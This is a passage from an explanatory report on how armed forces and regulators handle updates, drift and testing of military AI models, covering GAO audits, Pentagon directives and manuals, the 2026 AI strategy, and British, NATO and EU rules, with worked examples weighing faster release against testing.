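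All these figures come from officials who ran the project or companies that sell the tools, and the 97% comes from one exercise. They cover speed, but not how many mines an updated model finds or how many it misses that the earlier version detected. According to Bloomberg, Campbell said that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions were two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors.

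The Navy has since expanded the work. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a contract worth up to $99.7 million, awarded in April 2026 during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer gave a hypothetical example in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. The example assumes that suitable sonar images of Iranian mines are available, and the Navy was not immediately able to comment. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a Navy team's leader says that developers can build target recognition once the data is stored, labelled and accessible.

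Another vendor, Striveworks (2026), claims an even shorter time, saying in a press release about its work for the Army that operators can retrain or adapt models "in minutes rather than months". Even if training took no time, the imaginary army would need 50 days to label the netted trucks with its present staff and 15 days to watch for a fault that appears on one flight in 100. A meaningful update time would run from the day the enemy first uses the nets to the day most drones have a tested fix.

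### The Army's programmes and the Pentagon's rules

The US Army's Project Linchpin was meant to give many Army projects shared AI infrastructure and testing services so that each would not have to build its own. Its current status is unclear. An April 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lists Linchpin among 13 AI purchases and marks three of the others, but not Linchpin, as retired. However, the contracts the auditors examined date from February 2025 or earlier.

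The Army has also started a newer initiative, Project ARIA. *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes one of the project's three parts as a "model armory" to deliver AI tools to soldiers in the field. The armory's purpose overlaps with Linchpin's, and it is unclear whether the armory will replace Linchpin, use its infrastructure or operate beside it.

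The Army is also trying to shorten approvals. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army opened a platform in October 2026 to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software, and that it plans to use advanced AI models in the security testing. Security accreditation can establish that an update contains no known vulnerability, but not that the updated system can still recognise an ambulance.

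Lugo and Davis examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software cover how a project should handle retraining. They took a hypothetical targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for software. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. They then rated the support in the rules and supporting guidance as explicit, partial or absent on each of five matters.

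| Matter | Support for the targeting system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The detailed advice is in separate guidance that a project may overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required standards for labels, data versions and the data needed for retraining |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record that links data, weights and settings for each release |
| Life after deployment | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
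| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review before development begins |

The flight-planning program had far fewer difficulties, which suggests that the gaps come from learning and not just from generally loose rules. One likely result of these gaps is that a project treats a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks it needs. Lugo and Davis propose a special branch of the pathway for AI, with required documents that state the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

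The study is limited because one person made all the judgements, the system was imaginary, and the analysis stopped at planning. It can show that a project could follow the written rules and still have no trigger for retraining. It can't show how many real projects lack one, since a capable project office could write its own trigger.

### Rights, tests and forgotten lessons

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and draws on 44 contracts and agreements. The purchases are not a representative sample, so the report shows which problems can occur but not how common they are.

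Data rights determine who can retrain a model. Officials on some of the more established projects told GAO that the government should prioritize owning the data over buying the algorithm. If the army owns its images and labels, it can have another company train a replacement instead of having to keep paying the first supplier or start again. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share one model's outputs with its partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. Project Maven staff still wanted more training on data rights after holding a two-day meeting on the subject.

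Testing has to be in the contract too. FEMA saved time on another purchase by using an existing contract, but could not then require the vendor to test the product after the award. Maven began without well-defined requirements in order to move quickly, and its officials later found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They have since added performance requirements, and they give several vendors small trial contracts before making a larger commitment.

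Costs continue after the first version of a model. Linchpin's officials said buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure that supports it over time. For another Army project, a targeting aid for combat vehicles, vendors proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected that proposal.

GAO's main finding is that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require it. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike its training data. They told the vendor about these problems but did not write them down for colleagues. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor by 12 months, but had retired the project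 by February 2026. A unit that inherited the army's vehicle model without a note about snow would be in the same position as those FEMA colleagues. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

### When the vendor changes the model

The army can at least decide when to update a model that it owns. But if it rents the language model in its data centre from a vendor, the vendor can change the weights, the hardware or the hidden instructions that accompany each question, or retire the model.

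Vendors can add AI components that buyers did not request. GAO describes a federal agency that bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a chatbot for which there was no defined requirement. Such additions can bring improvements quickly, but GAO warns that buying without AI-specific terms raises the risk of drift and unexpected costs.

Customers also replace hosted models for their own reasons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to complete a fast-tracked move of its classified work away from Anthropic's models. Replacing a model gives a system a new component, but the system's prompts, thresholds and test results were produced for the old one. The new model will fail on some cases that the old one handled, even if it is better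 on average.

Checking for this takes more questions than users might expect. Suppose the old and new models differ in whether they are right on a share d of questions, and the army wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / δ²

If d is 10% and δ is 2 points, n is about 1,550 questions with known answers. The army's nightly set has only 300, so somebody has to write about 1,250 more before the vendor announces a change. The Pentagon aims to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to write the questions afterwards.

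Federal buyers can base contract terms on memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. According to Lugo and Davis, it supports continued testing after the award, independent evaluation, rules for updates and rollback, and performance standards that a new version must meet before it goes into service. GAO adds that agencies should test with data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data in use. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, already runs a set of performance tests on leading models, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

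For the army's language model, a useful contract would name an exact version and forbid unannounced changes to its weights, number format or hidden instructions. It would require the supplier to keep the old version available for several months alongside the new one, so that the army could compare them on its own questions. It would also let the army keep its prompts, logs and corrected answers when the contract ends, because it needs them to test a replacement.

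Such terms delay a vendor's changes but do not prevent the vendor from going out of business or ending a service when the contract expires. An army that needs the same model for ten years has to keep a copy of the weights and run the model on its own servers. It has to pay for the hardware and maintain the surrounding software itself, and it may still be using the old model when its opponents have a much better one.

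## What do defence and civil safety authorities require, and is it done?

Armed forces may write monitoring and rollback into their contracts out of prudence or because they are required to. In the United States, Congress passes statutes, which only Congress can change. The Pentagon issues directives and manuals, which bind its own staff but which its leaders can rewrite or waive. Its guidebooks, toolkits and statements of principle are advice, and the guidebooks contain most of its detailed methods for testing AI components.

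### The directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known binding rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect in January 2023, replacing a 2012 version, and aims to make failures of autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

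The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for new tests if a weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. This covers a retrained model, but not obviously drift, because the weapon itself has not changed.

The directive would also do little about the imaginary army's drone if the drone only reported vehicles to an analyst, who then ordered an attack. Such a drone is not a weapon, but if it reported an ambulance as a launcher, the ambulance could still be hit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

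The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. One of its aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead of a full rewrite, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

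### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) deals more directly with non-determinism, bias and drift. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets procedures for operational testing, in which a separate organisation checks whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. Every part of the department that acquires AI-enabled or autonomous systems must follow it.

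The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so both can measure the finished model the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three and includes some unlike the training data, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. Snow images would belong in it even if the army's crews had collected training images only in summer.

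The manual's strictest requirements concern drift. Testers must make it possible to detect drift promptly and support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. The programme manager must specify in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also evaluate the model as installed, including any effects of compression or conversion, which is the right rule for a drone that runs an 8-bit copy of the model.

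The manual tells testers to consider that separate training runs on the same data can produce different models. It has no comparable instruction about a fixed model that gives different answers to the same question.

The manual is weaker on bias. It lists tracking bias among the things that model testing "may include", though it does require testers to evaluate a system against the Pentagon's five ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be equitable, meaning fair and unbiased. Testers who followed the manual would probably discover the vehicle model's weakness over snow, because they have to assess performance across all the conditions of use. But the manual leaves each programme to choose its own limits for gaps between subgroups and for other error rates.

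The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It would cover the army's vehicle detector but not the language model in the data centre.

### A strategy built on speed

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In a summary for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda that set a wartime pace for AI, data and innovation. The strategy's goal is to have vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* will meet monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery.

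On that wording, the board could set aside most of Manual 5000.101, because it is the Pentagon's own policy, but not the statutes behind it. One of those statutes bars a major weapon programme from going into full production until operational testing is complete. A new version of a recognition model on an existing drone is unlikely to count as a major programme, so the safeguards on it are mostly rules that the board can waive.

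The 30-day target applies to the kind of AI that the manual does not cover. GovCIO Media reports that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to offer generative models to its 3 million personnel. The newest and most widely available models are therefore deployed fastest, with no binding procedure for operational tests. They may still go through other tests, such as security reviews.

The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, the term now includes using models without vendor restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy makes a model's objectivity a main criterion for buying it, but a model that is objective in this sense could still have very different error rates over sand and snow.

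The Pentagon still publishes the manual on its directives website, but the manual may change because the strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to align existing AI policy guidance with the new approach.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader binding rule in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that applies across the ministry. It covers AI in office software as well as in weapons, from planning and data collection through testing to use and retirement. Projects have to assess ethical risks, including bias, and the most serious go to senior officials or ministers. Each major part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Like the American manual, the publication leaves projects to set their own error rates.

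In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. They include reliability, the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, and steps to minimise bias. These are political commitments, and each member decides how to put them into practice.

### Aircraft, cars and the EU's AI Act

Civil regulators have made less progress than their industries' strong safety records might suggest. Much of what they have produced so far is proposals and voluntary standards.

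Under the rules for ordinary aircraft software, developers are expected to trace their code back to requirements, which is impossible for model weights because they are set by training. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore published guidance on what it calls learning assurance. Developers would show that their data represent the stated operating conditions, that training gives stable results and that the model still meets its requirements on the aircraft's own hardware. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA published a first formal proposal for rules, and it took comments until February 2026.

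The aviation industry's own standard for AI was still a draft in late 2025. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. Regulators often accept compliance with such a standard as evidence that a manufacturer has met the law. Without one, each manufacturer has to negotiate with the regulator over what evidence it will accept.

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It builds on two older standards. One covers faults in a car's electronics, such as a failed camera. The other covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as when the camera works but the model does not recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds advice on managing training data, building a safety argument for an AI component and checking its performance on the road. "PAS"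 marks a provisional document, which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years. It is voluntary for carmakers unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, although its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those duties cover all three problems:

- Accuracy has to suit the system's purpose and stay consistent throughout its life, and the instructions have to state it.
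- Developers must use data that represent the people and places concerned, and must look for harmful biases and correct them.
- They must collect evidence of how the system performs after sale. If it keeps learning, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs, as happened when the army's planning software sent its drones back to the same valley.

The Act also lets developers describe future changes at the first assessment and make them later without another assessment, much as American medical regulators do. It sets no limit on the gap between subgroups. The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which other EU laws govern, but future rules under those laws must take its requirements into account.

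The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army would have no obligations under the Act for a model that finds enemy trucks. If a border police force used the same model, the exemption would no longer cover it.

This exemption leaves armed forces to check their own systems. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator, but a defence ministry usually tests and approves the systems it buys and uses. The testers' independence therefore depends on how much authority and how many staff the ministry gives them.

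### What GAO found

GAO's October 2026 review provides unusually detailed public evidence of whether the Pentagon follows its own advice. It examined six tenets of Responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, that the deputy secretary set out in a May 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed to NPR that the tenets are not rules: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The results therefore do not show whether programmes comply with Manual 5000.101 or Directive 3000.09.

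GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and NPR report these answers:

| Subject | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
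| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said their project had none |
| Risks in operational use | 6 offices had identified some, 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The three officials who did not know whether monitoring was planned are a concern, because a project that has not planned for monitoring will probably lack the components that collect labels and detect drift. Their answers do not establish that monitoring was unplanned, however, since some of the projects were at an early stage and another official may have known the answer. The seven who expected monitoring were describing plans, which may not work.

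GAO cautions that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. If all ten respondents had expected monitoring, as many as 26% of projects could still have lacked it. Because GAO did not choose its cases at random, these ranges understate the uncertainty.

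The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, five months before the January strategy, so it cannot show whether the push for speed has made monitoring better or worse.

Some answers suggest why Responsible AI is hard to put into practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the review, the Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Under the manual, programme managers are to secure testers' access to training data and model specifications, but they can do so only if the vendor agrees.

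### Unfinished plans and empty posts

GAO's other findings come from the Pentagon's own records and officials, so they do not depend on the survey. In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 pieces of work needed to put the tenets into practice. In April 2026, 29 of them (45%) were still incomplete. The count does not show whether the incomplete items matter more or less than the rest.

The division in charge of this work had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during an ongoing reorganisation. It had moved the AI office, which previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Pentagon's research chief.

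A council meant to help the services solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that staff had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they had run into difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets how often it must meet, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

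The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither as of 22 October. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO also wants Congress to consider enforcing two older recommendations, one of which is that the Pentagon identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon had planned to finish labelling the relevant jobs by September 2026, but according to GAO, it said it needed more money to do so.

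The office that wrote Manual 5000.101 has also shrunk. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the 1980s to assess weapons independently before full production. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own test organisations carry out most operational tests, so the number of tests need not fall by half. But the central office approves test plans and reports independently to Congress, and it now has far fewer people to examine systems that are harder to test than earlier ones.

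In 2026 the Pentagon called for new tools to evaluate AI, under the name Mystic Depot. Better tools could let a small staff test more systems, but people still have to choose the scenes, check the labels and decide what result is good enough.

### Is a slow approval the greater danger?

Hegseth argues that delay puts troops at risk. In a January 2026 speech, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying barriers in testing and contracting would count as operational risks, "not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". When he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

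Drift strengthens this argument, because a model's test results can be out of date by the time a long approval process ends. The imaginary army's fix for white nets arrived after the snow had melted. In Ukraine, changes in jamming undermined some drones with machine vision within months.

Critics reply that AI is being deployed faster than the means of evaluating it are developing. In a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a new directive shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also concerned about the compressed timetable for rewriting the policy. In September three other senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events suggested agencies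 had put adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly argued that trust would speed adoption. Project Maven's early experience supports that argument, since analysts in Somalia stopped using software that marked too much.

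Comparing the risk of delaying an update with the risk of releasing it early requires measurements. Suppose the army's drones photograph 1,000 vehicles a day, and the old model classifies 74% of them correctly while the update classifies 90% correctly. Each day of delay would then lead to 160 extra errors, or 9,600 over a 60-day review. But suppose the update also mistakes 2.5% of ambulances for missile launchers, compared with 0.5% for the old model. If 20 of the vehicles each day are ambulances, releasing the update 60 days early would lead to 24 more ambulances being mistaken for missile launchers.

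The first figure is a reason to release the update and the second is a reason to wait, but officials can't know the second without a test. The army already has 600 labelled images of ambulances and can run both versions on them in an afternoon. Much of a 60-day review may be spent waiting for meetings and signatures, so shortening that wait could save more time than skipping the test, without losing any evidence.

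Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to shorten the wait for one class of equipment, defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step will have a responsible owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, approvers will give interim or time-limited permission while the remaining paperwork continues. Under the memorandum, success requires both delivering the equipment and ensuring that operators can use it lawfully and safely.

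Time-limited permission would suit AI components well, but the Pentagon would need to take care if it extended another part of the memorandum to them. That part requires each service to accept another's existing test results and bars it from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids unnecessary repeat work for a radar, but moving a recognition model from desert to snow can matter more than any change to the equipment, and a reviewer might not regard the move as a change.

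The Pentagon also wants to learn more from use in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October from the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce the new command by October 2027. They wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that nobody would declare a system ready on paper. Realistic trials can reveal failures that testing on a fixed set of images would miss. Combat is a poor substitute for a test, however, because a failure does harm before there is evidence of it, and nobody may ever learn what a destroyed target was.

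Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing a law that sets minimum requirements for testing and monitoring, which the Barrier Removal Board could not waive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step, but a panel's approval does not make a law. Laws are slow to change, so one that fixed particular test methods could soon be out of date. A law that required every programme to state its error limits, monitor them and report the results would stay relevant for longer.
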